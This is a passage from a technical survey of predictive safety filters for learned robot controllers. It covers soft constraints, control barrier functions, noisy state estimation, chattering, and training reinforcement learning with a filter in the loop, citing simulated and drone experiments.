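and allows only plans on which g stays above a chosen threshold. If a = 0.01 and b = 0.0025, then g = 0.8. In a region with little data, b might rise to 0.09, and g would fall to 0.1. For several state variables, UPSi uses an average of such ratios.

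The ratio compares the networks' disagreement with the noise rather than with the distance to a limit. Considerable disagreement can therefore pass the test on a very noisy machine, and even a small disagreement can fail it when there is almost no noise.

Within the region that passes, UPSi predicts a sequence of ellipsoids that should contain the machine's future states. It computes each ellipsoid from the previous one using a linear approximation of the combined network model, then enlarges it to account for noise and approximation error. Every ellipsoid must lie within the limits, and the last one must also lie in the terminal set. The terminal set can expand as more data comes in, but the first one requires a controller that is already known to be safe, which also supplies the first training data.

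The paper proves that the ellipsoids contain all states the machine can reach, under several assumptions. In the region that passes the test, the networks must never underestimate the noise, and their combined prediction must be correct on average. The true noise must be bounded, and the designer needs limits on how quickly the dynamics and the noise can change from state to state.

The networks' uncertainty is therefore an estimate, and the proof turns it into a bound only if the estimate is good enough. The networks can agree and still all be wrong in the same way, because they learn from the same data and usually have the same structure. Bayesian regression has a similar weakness if its formula cannot describe the machine, but a short formula is easier for an engineer to check against known physics than a neural network is.

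The tests combined UPSi with model-based policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that trains the controller partly on data generated by the ensemble. The filter and the learning method can therefore share one model. On standard benchmarks for safe exploration, the paper reports that exploration was substantially safer with UPSi than with earlier neural network filters, and that task performance was comparable to the same learning method without a filter. The tested version of UPSi included practical simplifications, so the results are evidence that the approach is useful but do not test the proven guarantee.

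### A filter trained without a model

With a linear model, an MPSC filter solves a quadratic program for a vector y, which contains the planned inputs and must satisfy Hy + b ≥ 0. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* keeps this form but learns the program's parameters without an explicit model.

In MPSC, the designer calculates H and b from the model and the limits. Each row of the inequality is then a limit on a predicted state or a planned input, and any y that satisfies every row is a safe plan according to the model. If H and b are instead trained for high reward, the rows need not have this meaning, and y may not describe anything the machine will do.

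The proof of recursive feasibility then no longer applies, because it relies on the machine arriving at or near the second state of the old plan, and y no longer has to contain such a plan. A solution to the learned program is therefore not a certificate by itself, even if the filter works well in practice.

A certificate requires a separate analysis of the trained filter and the machine together. This analysis is easier for a quadratic program than for a large neural network. If b and the linear part of the objective depend linearly on the state and the proposed input, the solution is piecewise linear and can be analyzed one piece at a time. But the analysis must also cover how the machine responds to each input, which again requires a model with an error bound.

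Without a model, the designer can only test the filter. If 1,000 independent test runs produce no violation, the designer can be 95% confident that the chance of a violation is below about 0.3% per run. This bound applies only to runs with the same kind of starting states, disturbances and proposed inputs as in the test. A learned controller that continues to train may soon propose different inputs.

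## When the model, its error bound or the measurements are wrong

The guarantee of an MPSC filter rests on five assumptions. The table shows what goes wrong first when one of them is false.

| Assumption | What fails first if it is false |
|---|---|
| The model error stays within its bound | The machine leaves the tube, and the next planning problem may have no solution |
| The measured state is correct | The machine can break a limit while the filter still finds a plan at every step |
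| The written constraints cover every hazard | The machine can run into the missing hazard, again while the filter finds plans |
| A plan exists at the start | The filter has no input to return at the first step |
| The solver finishes in time | The filter has no new plan and must use the stored one |

When the model error exceeds its bound, the filter may fail to find a feasible plan before the system violates a constraint, which gives some warning. In the example of the cart whose brakes delivered only 80% of the commanded deceleration, the filter could no longer find a feasible plan at p = 9.6, before the cart crossed the limit at 10.

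A wrong measurement may go undetected. Suppose the cart's position sensor always reads 1 m too low. The filter still finds a plan at every step, and it lets the cart stop where the sensor reads 10 m, although the cart is actually at 11 m. Comparing the readings with the model's predictions does not reveal the fault, because the cart moves in the same way everywhere on the track.

None of the five assumptions is about the learned controller, so the guarantee holds even if the proposed inputs are random or an attacker chooses them to cause damage. But an attacker who can falsify the measured state or the model can get the cart past its limit. This matters when one neural network both estimates the state from camera images and proposes the input, because the filter can correct a bad input but can't protect against a bad state estimate.

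Hostile proposals also make the other assumptions more important, because they can hold the machine at the edge of its safe set, where even a small unexpected error pushes it out. A well-behaved learned controller may rarely bring the machine near the edge, so a wrong error bound can go unnoticed for a long time.

### When no plan exists

An accident may still be avoidable when the planning problem has no solution. The machine may only need a plan longer than N steps, or it may have used up part of a safety margin or already be slightly past a limit. For example, a cart standing at p = 10.05 could reverse, but its planning problem has no solution because the first state of every plan breaks the limit.

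According to *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021), the major drawback of filters that compute their plans during operation is that a minor error in the design assumptions can leave the filter without an input just when the machine most needs one. The stored plan may not help, because the filter computed it for a state that the machine did not reach. Planning for larger errors makes such cases rarer, but a disturbance can still exceed the larger bound.

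### Soft constraints

Engineers often deal with this by making the state limits soft, so that a plan may violate them at a price. Let us write the permitted states as those with c(x) ≤ 0, where c has one component per limit. For the cart, c is p − 10. The soft constraint is

c(x_i) ≤ ξ_i with ξ_i ≥ 0

where the slack ξ_i is the violation that the plan may use at step i. The terminal condition gets a slack too. The input limits stay hard, because no price makes a motor stronger. The planning problem now always has a solution.

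If the penalty on constraint violations is low, the filter may accept a violation to stay close to the proposal. Didier (2025), in *Safety, Stability and Performance in Learning-Based Control Using Predictive Control Methods*, notes that with a suitable penalty, any solution to the hard problem also solves the soft one. Wabersich and Zeilinger describe a version that needs no such penalty. It first finds the smallest total slack without considering the proposal, then finds the input closest to the proposal within that slack. If a plan without violations exists, all slacks are zero and the filter works as before.

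However, neither version guarantees that the machine returns to its safe set. Consider a cleaning robot that must keep a certain distance from furniture. Someone pushes it into a corner where it is 0.1 m too close. The only way out takes it through two positions where it is 0.4 m too close before it reaches the terminal set. With N = 5, staying put needs a slack of 0.1 at each of steps 0 to 4 and, say, 0.1 for the terminal condition, or 0.6 in total. Leaving needs 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.9. The controller minimises total slack, so the robot stays put, and because the same is true at every later step, it never leaves the corner.

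### Predictive control barrier functions

Wabersich and Zeilinger change the first of the two problems so that the total slack has to decrease. For this they use a control barrier function, which measures how far the system is from a safe set. It is a continuous function h, defined on a region D, whose safe set S contains the states with h(x) ≤ 0. (Many texts use the opposite sign, with h positive inside the safe set.) The function must meet two conditions:

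- From every state in D outside S, some permitted input reduces h by at least Δh(x), where Δh is continuous and positive outside S.
- From every state in S, some permitted input keeps h at or below zero.

The first condition provides a way back to S and the second a way to stay there. As with the terminal set, the designer needs such a function only for a small region at the end of the plan. Let h_f be this terminal barrier function, and let the terminal set be the states where h_f is at most zero. At each time step, the filter first solves

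minimize α_f ξ_N + ‖ξ_0‖ + … + ‖ξ_(N−1)‖ over the inputs and slacks

subject to

x_0 = x(k)

x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i) and u_i in U for i = 0, …, N−1

c(x_i) ≤ ξ_i − Δ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for i = 0, …, N−1

h_f(x_N) ≤ ξ_N and ξ_N ≥ 0

The numbers Δ_i start at Δ_0 = 0 and increase with i, so the limits get slightly stricter at each step of the plan. The weight α_f puts a large penalty on ending outside the terminal set. The smallest total penalty that the filter finds is h_PB(x), the value of the predictive control barrier function at the current state x.

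The filter then fixes the slacks at the values it found and solves a second problem under the same constraints, minimizing ‖u_L − u_0‖ as the original filter does. It applies the resulting u_0. Since the first problem does not depend on u_L, the computer can solve it while the learned controller is still computing u_L.

If α_f is 1,000, the penalty for staying in the corner, where the terminal slack is 0.1, is now 100. The penalty for leaving is still about 0.9, plus a little for the tightening, so the robot leaves. To do so, it has to move closer to the furniture briefly.

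Suppose the cart's brakes work fully, but a gust has pushed it to p = 9.6 with a speed of 1.2. Even full braking takes it to 10.3, which violates the position constraint, so no plan is feasible for the original filter. With N = 3, the plan with the least slack uses the inputs −1, −1 and +0.8. It takes the cart to 10.3, back to 10 and then to a standstill at 9.6. To show the effect of tightening, the table gives the total slack at each state with no tightening and with Δ_i = 0.01i.

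| State of the cart | Total without tightening | Total with tightening |
|---|---|---|
| p = 9.6, v = 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| p = 10.3, v = 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| p = 10, v = −0.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two states, the slack permits only full braking, whatever the learned controller proposes. In the third, the total slack is zero and the learned controller can choose between inputs again. The cart returns to within its constraints with or without tightening, but without tightening the total slack does not fall in the first step, and a proof of recovery requires it to fall at every step.

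### Why the total slack falls

The proof again shifts the old plan by one step. Suppose the current plan uses the slacks ξ_0, …, ξ_N. After one step, ξ_0 drops out of the total because its state is in the past. A state that was i + 1 steps ahead is now i steps ahead, where its limit is looser by Δ_(i+1) − Δ_i, so its slack can shrink by this amount, or to zero if the slack was smaller than this amount.

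The shifted plan also needs a new last input. If the old plan ended outside the terminal set, the terminal barrier function supplies an input that reduces h_f, and with it the terminal slack. The old end state becomes an ordinary state of the plan and may need slack of its own. The weight α_f must therefore be large enough for the reduction in terminal slack to outweigh this extra slack.

If the old plan ended inside the terminal set, its end adds no slack. Some earlier slack must then have been positive, since otherwise the total would already be zero. That slack either drops out of the total or shrinks because of the tightening.

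In both cases, the shifted plan has a smaller total than the old one, and the new optimum cannot be larger than the shifted plan's total. This holds for any plan that stays within the slacks, including the one from the second problem, so nothing the learned controller proposes can prevent the recovery.

Wabersich and Zeilinger conclude that h_PB is itself a control barrier function. Its safe set, the states where h_PB is zero, is invariant and attracts every state for which h_PB is at most α_f γ_f. Here γ_f is a level of h_f below which the terminal barrier function is valid. Because of the tightening, this set lies inside the original filter's safe set and is slightly smaller. A larger α_f allows recovery from larger violations, until the numbers become too large for the solver to handle.

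The theorem assumes an exact model and no further disturbances during the recovery, and it doesn't bound how long the recovery takes. It also assumes the machine can survive a violation. This is reasonable for a temperature limit or a lane edge with free space beyond it. For a wall, the assumption fails, and the designer has to place the soft limit some distance in front of it.

### Recovery in simulation

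Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the method on two simulated systems that started outside their limits. The first was an unstable linear system with two state variables and one input, each limited to ±1. With N = 20 and limits that tightened by 0.005 per step, the safe set still covered almost all permitted states. The runs they show started at the edge of the region from which the theorem guarantees recovery, and all returned to the safe set.

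The second was a car with a target speed of 5 m/s that had to stay within 2 m of a centre line and within 45 degrees of the line's direction. The filter planned 50 steps ahead, each 0.05 s long. The runs again started from the extreme points of the recovery region, and all converged to the safe set.

These results illustrate the theorem under its own assumptions, since the equations of motion contain no disturbances. The car's terminal barrier function also relies on an optimization that must find the worst-case state in a region. The optimization can miss it, as can the search that Tearle and colleagues ran for their terminal set.

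### Disturbances that continue

In the ETH Zurich thesis, Didier analyzes disturbances that continue during the recovery. As long as the state stays in the recovery region, it ends up near the safe set, at a distance that depends on the size of the disturbances. The method thus tolerates some disturbance without a design change, but the machine may remain past a limit for as long as the disturbance lasts.

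Didier also proposes a robust version, which keeps the slacks and adds a tube of fixed size, as in the 2018 filter for linear systems. The terminal barrier function still only has to work for the model without errors. The safe set is invariant and attracts the states around it for all disturbances within the design bound. The slacks are meant for larger disturbances.

Didier compared the two versions on an unstable linear system with two state variables and a horizon of N = 100. The controller always proposed the largest permitted input, which pushed the first state toward its limit of 1. Each of the seven runs had a different constant disturbance, from zero up to the largest the robust version allowed for.

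With the original version and no disturbance, the state stopped exactly at the limit. As the disturbance grew, the state settled further beyond it. With the two largest disturbances, the state left the recovery region and the system became unstable. Testing the original version only without a disturbance would not have revealed this instability. The robust version kept the state within its limits in all seven runs.

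Both versions also leave the learned controller few inputs to choose from while the total slack is positive, because the second problem may use no more slack than the minimum. Didier therefore replaces the two problems with one, in which the total slack only has to fall by a share of the reduction that the shifted plan would achieve. A parameter ρ between 0 and 1 sets this share. At ρ = 0, the total must fall by the full reduction, while values near 1 let it fall slowly.

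Didier tested this on a simulated lane change, with a model of a miniature car and a lane 0.4 m wide. A simple control law simulated a driver who always steered away from the lane, and a disturbance of up to 0.5 degrees acted on the car's heading at every step. Both the robust two-problem version and the single-problem version with ρ = 0.5 brought the car into the lane, and ρ makes the lane change less abrupt. The car then drove along the edge of the lane because the driver kept trying to leave it. Both versions needed more than 100 ms of computing for each 50 ms time step, so they would be too slow to control a real car on the same computer.

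### Noisy and partial measurements

A recovery mechanism cannot help if the filter has the wrong state. If the position sensor reads 1 m too low, the cart can be at p = 11 while the filter receives p = 10 and computes a total slack of zero.

Even healthy sensors are noisy, and they rarely measure every state variable. The usual solution is an estimator, which runs the model alongside the machine and corrects its state whenever a measurement differs from the prediction. If the filter treats the estimate as the true state, its guarantee no longer holds. Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022), in *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, therefore combine the filter with an estimator whose error has a known bound. They describe the machine by

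x⁺ = f(x, u) + Ew

y = g(x, u) + Fw

where y is the measurement and w contains both the disturbances and the sensor noise. The magnitude of w is at most w̄. The matrices E and F determine how w affects the state and the measurement.

The estimator must pull its estimate toward the true state faster than noise can drive the two apart. If ē is the current bound on the error, measured with a suitable function of the true and estimated states, the bound one step later is

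ē⁺ = ρē + σ

Here ρ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to Didier's parameter, and σ depends on w̄. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, for example, an initial bound of 1 falls to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3, and approaches 0.2. The designer can compute these values before the machine runs.

Brunke and colleagues also use an estimator that fits several recent measurements at once. Its bound accounts for how well the measurements match the model. If this bound fails a check, the simpler estimator takes over.

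For the constraint tightening, they build on a method for plain MPC with noisy measurements. The method follows two distances along the plan. One is the bound ē_i on the distance between the true state and the estimate. The other is a bound s_i on the distance between the estimate and the plan, which follows

s_(i+1) = ρ_s s_i + a(ē_i) + b(w̄)

The factor ρ_s is below 1 because a feedback controller steers the estimate back toward the plan. The terms a and b grow with the estimation error and with w̄. Estimation error leaves the plan less room within the limits for two reasons. The true state may differ from the estimate, and each correction by the estimator can move the estimate away from the plan. The limits must hold for every true state that these two bounds allow. Since each bound is a single number per step, the planning problem needs little more computation than one without them.

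Brunke and colleagues prove that their filter keeps the system within its constraints despite the disturbances. They demonstrate the filter in simulation on an uncertain mass-spring-damper system, which is much simpler than the case that motivates their work, a robot that has to infer its state from high-dimensional sensor data.

The estimator can only work if the sensors provide enough information. If the cart has only a speed sensor, an error in the estimate of its initial position never shrinks, so no ρ below 1 exists. The assumed noise bound can also be wrong. If a position sensor has been 1 m off from the start, the estimate can settle 1 m from the true position while the computed bound ē still falls to its small final value.

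## What the filter does to the learned controller

Even when every assumption holds, a filter changes how the machine moves, and a controller that learned its task without the filter may respond badly. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) describes a humanoid robot copying a reference motion in which the hand enters a forbidden region. The filter keeps the robot's hand outside the region, and the resulting gap between the hand and its reference position makes the controller reach forward again.

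A lasting conflict of this kind can cause chattering, in which the machine oscillates near a limit because the filter alternately allows the controller's input and corrects it. Suppose the cart is standing at p = 10, the controller proposes +1 at every step, and a gust moves the cart back to 9.8. The filter now allows an input of +0.2, because the cart can still stop at exactly 10, and one second later the filter has to apply −0.2 to stop it there. The same thing happens after the next gust.

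The filter allows this because its objective counts only the change to the next input. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), still uses this objective. The objective also lets a machine approach a limit fast and then brake hard. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that both effects can threaten safety. If the experiments used to measure the model error did not include such rapid input changes, the true error may exceed its assumed bound.

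### Counting later changes

The multi-step filter by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues counts the changes to the next M inputs. It first simulates the learned controller π_L on the model, starting from the measured state:

û_j = π_L(x̄_j) and x̄_(j+1) = f(x̄_j, û_j), with x̄_0 = x(k)

It then minimizes

w_0‖û_0 − u_0‖² + w_1‖û_1 − u_1‖² + … + w_(M−1)‖û_(M−1) − u_(M−1)‖²

under the usual constraints. The weights w_j can decrease with j, since predictions further ahead are less reliable. With M = 1, this is the standard filter. The proof of recursive feasibility still holds, because only the objective is different.

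When the cart is at p = 6 and v = 2 and the controller always proposes +1, the standard filter changes the proposed inputs by 1, 2, 2 and 1. The squares of these changes add up to 10. Steady braking changes all four inputs by 1.5, and the squares add up to 9. With N = 4, M = 4 and equal weights, the multi-step filter therefore starts with −0.5, where the standard filter starts with 0. As it replans at each step, its largest change is 1.6, compared with 2 for the standard filter.

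The multi-step filter changes some inputs that are still safe to avoid larger changes later. It must also be able to query the controller, which rules out a human operator unless the filter uses an approximation of that person's behaviour. The simulated states x̄_j leave out the filter's own corrections, so near a limit the filter compares its plan with what the controller would do on a path the machine will not follow.

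Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the filter on a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor. Its controller tried to fly back and forth, 1.5 m to either side, but the limits allowed only 0.75 m. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 time steps each. The second column is the square root of the sum of the input's squared rates of change over the flight. The input is a target position, so the largest change is in metres.

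| Filter | Rate of change of the input | Largest change by the filter | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | – | – |
| M = 1 | 30.3 | 0.46 m | 76 |
| M = 2 | 23.2 | 0.45 m | 81 |
| M = 5 | 13.7 | 0.42 m | 175 |
| M = 10 | 6.2 | 0.30 m | 194 |
| M = 1 with smoothing | 15.9 | 0.44 m | 299 |

With M = 10, the oscillation near the limits shrank from 16.3 cm to 3.6 cm. The filter intervened more than twice as often as with M = 1, but more gently. The last row adds a penalty on every change of input from one step to the next, which Tearle and colleagues had used on their race car. The penalty also reduces chattering, but it makes the filter alter rapid movements that are safe.

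In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, the one-step filter chattered even though its model was almost exact. The multi-step filter reduced the rate of change of the input by up to 73%. Solving the planning problem took 7% longer with M = 2 and 60% longer with M = 10.

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) applies a similar idea to a barrier-function filter. The filter corrects early, using a learned estimate of how much correction will be needed later instead of simulating the controller at each step. The barrier constraints remain strict, so a poor estimate can cause unnecessary corrections but cannot disable the safety condition.

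### Training with the filter in the loop

Another remedy is to train the controller with the filter running. The controller then trains on the combined dynamics of the machine and the filter, so it can learn to avoid proposals that lead to awkward corrections. The filter also protects the machine during training.

When the filter changes an input, the learner can record either the proposed input or the applied one. For example, at p = 6 and v = 2, the cart's controller proposes +1 and the filter applies 0. If the learner records +1, its data describe the machine with the filter, whereas if it records 0, they describe the machine alone.

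Some algorithms must be trained on the inputs the controller proposed, even when the filter changed them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, is one of these because it compares how likely the old and new versions of the controller are to produce each recorded input. *FAITH* (2026), which trains humanoid robots with a learned filter, therefore gives PPO the proposed inputs together with the rewards earned under the filter.

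Off-policy methods can learn from inputs that the current controller did not choose, so they can train on either the proposed or the applied input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the applied input for the critic, the part of the learner that estimates future reward. Otherwise, the critic attributes results to inputs that the machine never received. This objection does not apply if the same filter will always be present, because proposing an input then does lead to the recorded result. If only applied inputs are recorded, the critic has no data on inputs that the filter would reject. Its estimates for those inputs are therefore unreliable, and the controller may drift toward one that the critic overestimates.

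*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stores both the proposed and the applied input, and trains the critic on the applied one. For the critic's one-step lookahead, the method first passes the controller's next proposal through the filter. A penalty discourages unsafe proposals.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps both inputs, using the proposed one to train the controller and the applied one to learn the dynamics model. This distinction is essential for an MPSC filter that updates its model during operation. If the cart's model learned from proposed inputs, its training data would include a case where an input of +1 left the speed unchanged, as if the motor were broken.

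### Why a controller comes to rely on the filter

At p = 6 and v = 2, the filter with N = 3 outputs 0 for every proposal from 0 to +1. The cart's motion and reward are the same for all of these proposals, so training does not favor a harmless one over a dangerous one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. A controller trained this way may fail when the filter is removed, even if it performs well with the filter in place.

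The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes:

r − α‖u_L − u‖²

where u is the applied input and α sets the size of the penalty. Proposing +1 to the cart now costs α, while proposing 0 costs nothing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) leaves the reward alone and instead adds a term to the controller's training objective that pulls its proposals toward the filtered ones.

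*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* points out that when the limits are soft, a more dangerous proposal may lead to a larger permitted violation instead of a larger correction. A penalty on the correction alone does not account for that violation.

### A drone trained with and without the filter

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used an MPSC filter to test three changes to training, separately and together: filtering the inputs, penalizing corrections, and starting each episode from a safe state. To find a safe state, they drew random states until the filter's planning problem had a solution. Without this step, an episode may begin in a state from which no filter can prevent a violation.

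A simulated Crazyflie with 12 state variables had to fly a figure eight in five seconds, within position limits 5% smaller than the figure. The reward depended only on how closely the drone followed the path, with a maximum return of 250 per flight. The researchers trained each version five times. They used PPO for every version, so the study does not compare the two ways of recording inputs. The table shows mean results. The versions trained with the filter use all three changes.

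| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of the input | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 83% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 | 0.2% |

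The rate of change in the table is for flights with the filter. Controllers trained without the filter earned a lower return when it was added, partly because the full figure eight does not fit within the limits. Those trained with the filter and a small penalty depended almost completely on the filter. At α = 10, the average return no longer depended on the filter, although results without it varied widely. Every version still broke the limits when the filter was off, so the penalty did not replace it.

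Training with the filter improved the return modestly. The best version trained with it scored 214, compared with 210 for the best one trained without it, while results within each version varied by about 14. The filter's much clearer benefit was reducing violations during training. The remaining violations (0.2%) occurred because the filter's state limits were soft.

Training with the filter and safe starting states needed 2.5 times fewer steps to exceed a return of 200. But with all three changes, each training step took about five times as long, so using fewer steps helps mainly when each step is slow or expensive, as on a real machine.

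Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained controllers in simulation and flew them on a real Crazyflie. The version with α = 1 achieved a return of 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for the controller trained without a filter or penalty. A controller trained with only a penalty on violations reached 312, and its inputs were smoother. For this simpler task, a well-chosen penalty during training was almost as good, as long as the filter ran during the flight.

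### Does filtering limit what the controller can learn?

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the long run. A perfect filter changes an input only if that input could take the machine out of the largest control invariant set. It leaves a safe controller's inputs unchanged, so every safe controller performs equally well with or without it. The filter also makes any other controller safe, so the best result with it is the best any safe controller can achieve. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one.

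The theorem requires the same filter in training and in use, but it does not require a penalty on interventions. The drone results are compatible with this. As α rose from 0.1 to 10, the return hardly changed, while the rate of change of the input fell by more than half. The reward did not measure smoothness, so a controller could chatter and still be nearly optimal.

An MPSC filter usually forbids some safe actions, because a short horizon and tightened limits make its safe set smaller than the largest possible one. Training cannot make these actions available to the controller. With a horizon of N = 2, for example, a cart that starts at rest can never go faster than 1 metre per second, however long its controller trains.

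Oh and colleagues tested their result on a simulated wheeled robot. One of their filters simulated the proposed input followed by a learned stopping policy, and let the input through only if the robot came to a safe stop. This resembles MPSC, but uses a fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. The robot never violated the constraints in five training runs on each of two tasks, and its return matched or exceeded that of the same learning method without a filter. On one task, which rewarded driving fast around a circle near walls, it also learned faster, though the theorem doesn't cover learning speed.

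### When the closest safe input is to stop

A controller whose training is finished cannot learn to adapt to the filter, and the filter's distance measure can then prevent it from completing its task. When the controller proposes driving toward an obstacle, the closest safe input is often to stop. If the controller keeps making the same proposal, the machine stays where it is.

Other filters have the same problem. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, note that a barrier-function filter can create resting points that the original controller does not have. They adjust the controller and the filter together, which removed some of the unwanted resting points in simulated obstacle avoidance.

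Stopping is especially wasteful when the controller knows another way to complete the task. In the parking tests by Jun and Joa, the standard filter stopped near the wall on the favored side, although the two maneuvers on the other side were still open. For each of the four maneuvers m, their own filter has a predicted path μ_m, a weight ω_m, and a covariance matrix Σ_m that describes how far the car may deviate from the path. Together, these define a probability density over whole paths x, called a Gaussian mixture:

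P(x) = Σ ω_m 𝒩(x; μ_m, Σ_m)

Here 𝒩 is the Gaussian density. The filter chooses the path that minimizes −log P(x) among those within the limits. Jun and Joa derive this objective from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Suppose a controller gives a weight of 0.7 to passing an obstacle 2 m to the left of its centre and 0.3 to passing 2 m to the right, with each option a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m. A wall blocks everything to the left of the centre. The closest remaining path to the left-hand option leads straight at the obstacle, where the car has to stop. Relative to the peak of a single Gaussian, the mixture has a density of 0.14 there and 0.30 on the right-hand path, so the new filter steers the car to the right. Averaging the two options would have aimed the car at the obstacle even without the wall.

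In this example, a solver can also miss the better path. As the path moves right from the centre, the density falls to 0.12 before it rises, so a solver that starts at the centre and makes only small improvements will stay there. This may be why the car stalled near an obstacle in the one scenario that Jun and Joa's filter failed at a horizon of 20 steps.

They also tested a filter that checks each maneuver separately and picks the safe path with the highest predicted reward. At either horizon, this filter parked the car in none of the 50 blocked scenarios, because a path that scores well over one or two seconds can still lead to a dead end. With 20 steps, it succeeded in 17 of the 50 open scenarios, compared with 49 for the mixture filter and 50 for the standard one. The mixture filter did much better than the standard one when the favored maneuver was blocked, but no better at this horizon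 when it was open.

Jun and Joa prove an upper bound on how much filtering can reduce reward, but the bound requires the divergence between the filtered and the original controller to be finite. If the filter always returns one exact input while the original controller draws from a continuous distribution, the divergence is infinite and the bound does not apply. The filter is also not guaranteed to be recursively feasible.

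### A distance that discourages stopping

Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Triggered Search*, change the distance itself. For a single input, their measure is

‖u − u_L‖² + (‖u‖ − ‖u_L‖)²

The second term penalizes a change in the size of the input. Suppose the learned controller commands a robot to move at 1 m/s straight into a wall. Under the usual squared distance, the penalty is 1 for stopping and 1.25 for moving sideways at 0.5 m/s, so the filter stops the robot. Under the new measure, the penalty is 2 for stopping and 1.5 for moving sideways, so the robot slides along the wall.

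The measure assigns the same penalty to moving left and moving right, and a larger one to stopping, which lies between them. It is therefore not convex, and a tiny change in the proposal can switch the answer from one side to the other. An MPSC filter that used this measure would no longer solve a quadratic program with a single solution that varies continuously with the proposal.

Deng and colleagues avoid this difficulty by sampling. Their robots receive only camera images, and a neural network predicts how a compact encoding of the image will change under a given plan. The researchers leave this network unchanged and train a small second network to estimate, from the predicted encodings, whether the plan will cause a violation. If the estimated risk is low enough, the robot carries out the plan as proposed. Otherwise, the method checks several hundred nearby plans, discards the risky ones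 and picks the remaining plan closest to the original.

The table compares the original controller with this method on five simulated tasks. A safe arrival means the robot reached its goal without a violation. The last two tasks involve pushing or moving objects, and the researchers used an adapted version for these.

| Task | Safe arrivals, original | Safe arrivals, with search | Violations, original | Violations, with search |
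|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 75.5% | 88.2% | 21.5% | 2.3% |
| Robot arm | 8.5% | 50.2% | 84.5% | 37.8% |
| Maze | 50.0% | 77.3% | 50.0% | 8.6% |
| Cube | 97.5% | 97.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| T-shaped block | 75.6% | 75.7% | 16.5% | 15.4% |

Most of the improvement came from the risk check and the search. When Deng and colleagues kept the search the same and changed only the distance used for the final choice, safe arrivals in the maze rose from 72.1% to 75.8%, and needless stops fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per run. Safe arrivals hardly changed in the other two navigation and arm tasks. They repeated the comparison with a second version of the search, and violations rose in all six cases, by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. A robot that keeps moving near an obstacle has more chances to hit it, particularly when the risk estimate is imperfect.

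The method has no terminal set, and its only theorem is about efficiency. Skipping the search when the original plan passes the risk check provably gives the same behaviour as searching at every step. In 1,968 pairs of runs, the actions were identical with or without skipping, and skipping cut computing time by between 18% and 70%.

*Shield-Loco* (2026), a predictive filter for walking robots, accepts a sequence of planned footholds if a simulation predicts no violation. Otherwise, it searches for a sequence that satisfies the safety constraints and has a high task reward. It uses the original sequence only as a starting point and does not try to minimize the distance from it. The task reward favors sequences that keep the robot moving toward its goal, but the designer has to supply a reward that the filter can evaluate in simulation, which an ordinary MPSC filter does not need.

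## Tests in simulation and on vehicles, and the computing time

In their 2023 tutorial, Wabersich and colleagues tested a predictive safety filter and three alternatives on the same simulated task. The task used their inverted pendulum, with limits of 3 newton-metres on torque, 0.3 radians on tilt and 0.6 radians per second on speed. For the first six seconds, the controller proposed full torque, reversing direction every two seconds, to break the limits. For the last four seconds, it proposed torques from a feedback law that balances the pendulum but doesn't account for the limits. All the filters had an exact model.

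### Four filters on one pendulum

The simplest of the four is a switching filter. It passes proposals on until the state reaches the edge of an ellipse around the upright position, then lets a balancing feedback control the motor for a hundredth of a second. With θ for the tilt and ω for its speed, the feedback is

u = −40.62θ − 13.69ω

The ellipse is invariant under this feedback, but the feedback torque must not exceed 3 newton-metres anywhere in the ellipse. At zero speed, it reaches that limit at a tilt of only 0.074 radians, so the ellipse has to be small. According to the published matrices, it covers about 17% of the permitted states. The filter kept the pendulum safe, but near the edge of the ellipse the torque jumped rapidly back and forth.

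A reachability filter uses the largest control invariant set instead. For each state x, a computer calculates V(x), the smallest distance to the limits that the pendulum will ever have under the best possible motor inputs. If V(x) is negative, a violation is inevitable. The filter passes proposals on while V(x) is above 0.02, a margin for numerical error, and otherwise applies the input that raises V fastest. A calculation with the linearized equations suggests that the largest control invariant set covers about half of the permitted states. With this larger set, the filter intervened less often than the switching filter and its torque jumped less. The method suits a pendulum with two state variables, but Oh and colleagues note that computing V by dynamic programming does not scale beyond six state variables.

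The control barrier function in the comparison is

h = 1 − (θ²/a² + θω/(ab) + ω²/b²), with a = 0.137 and b = 0.274

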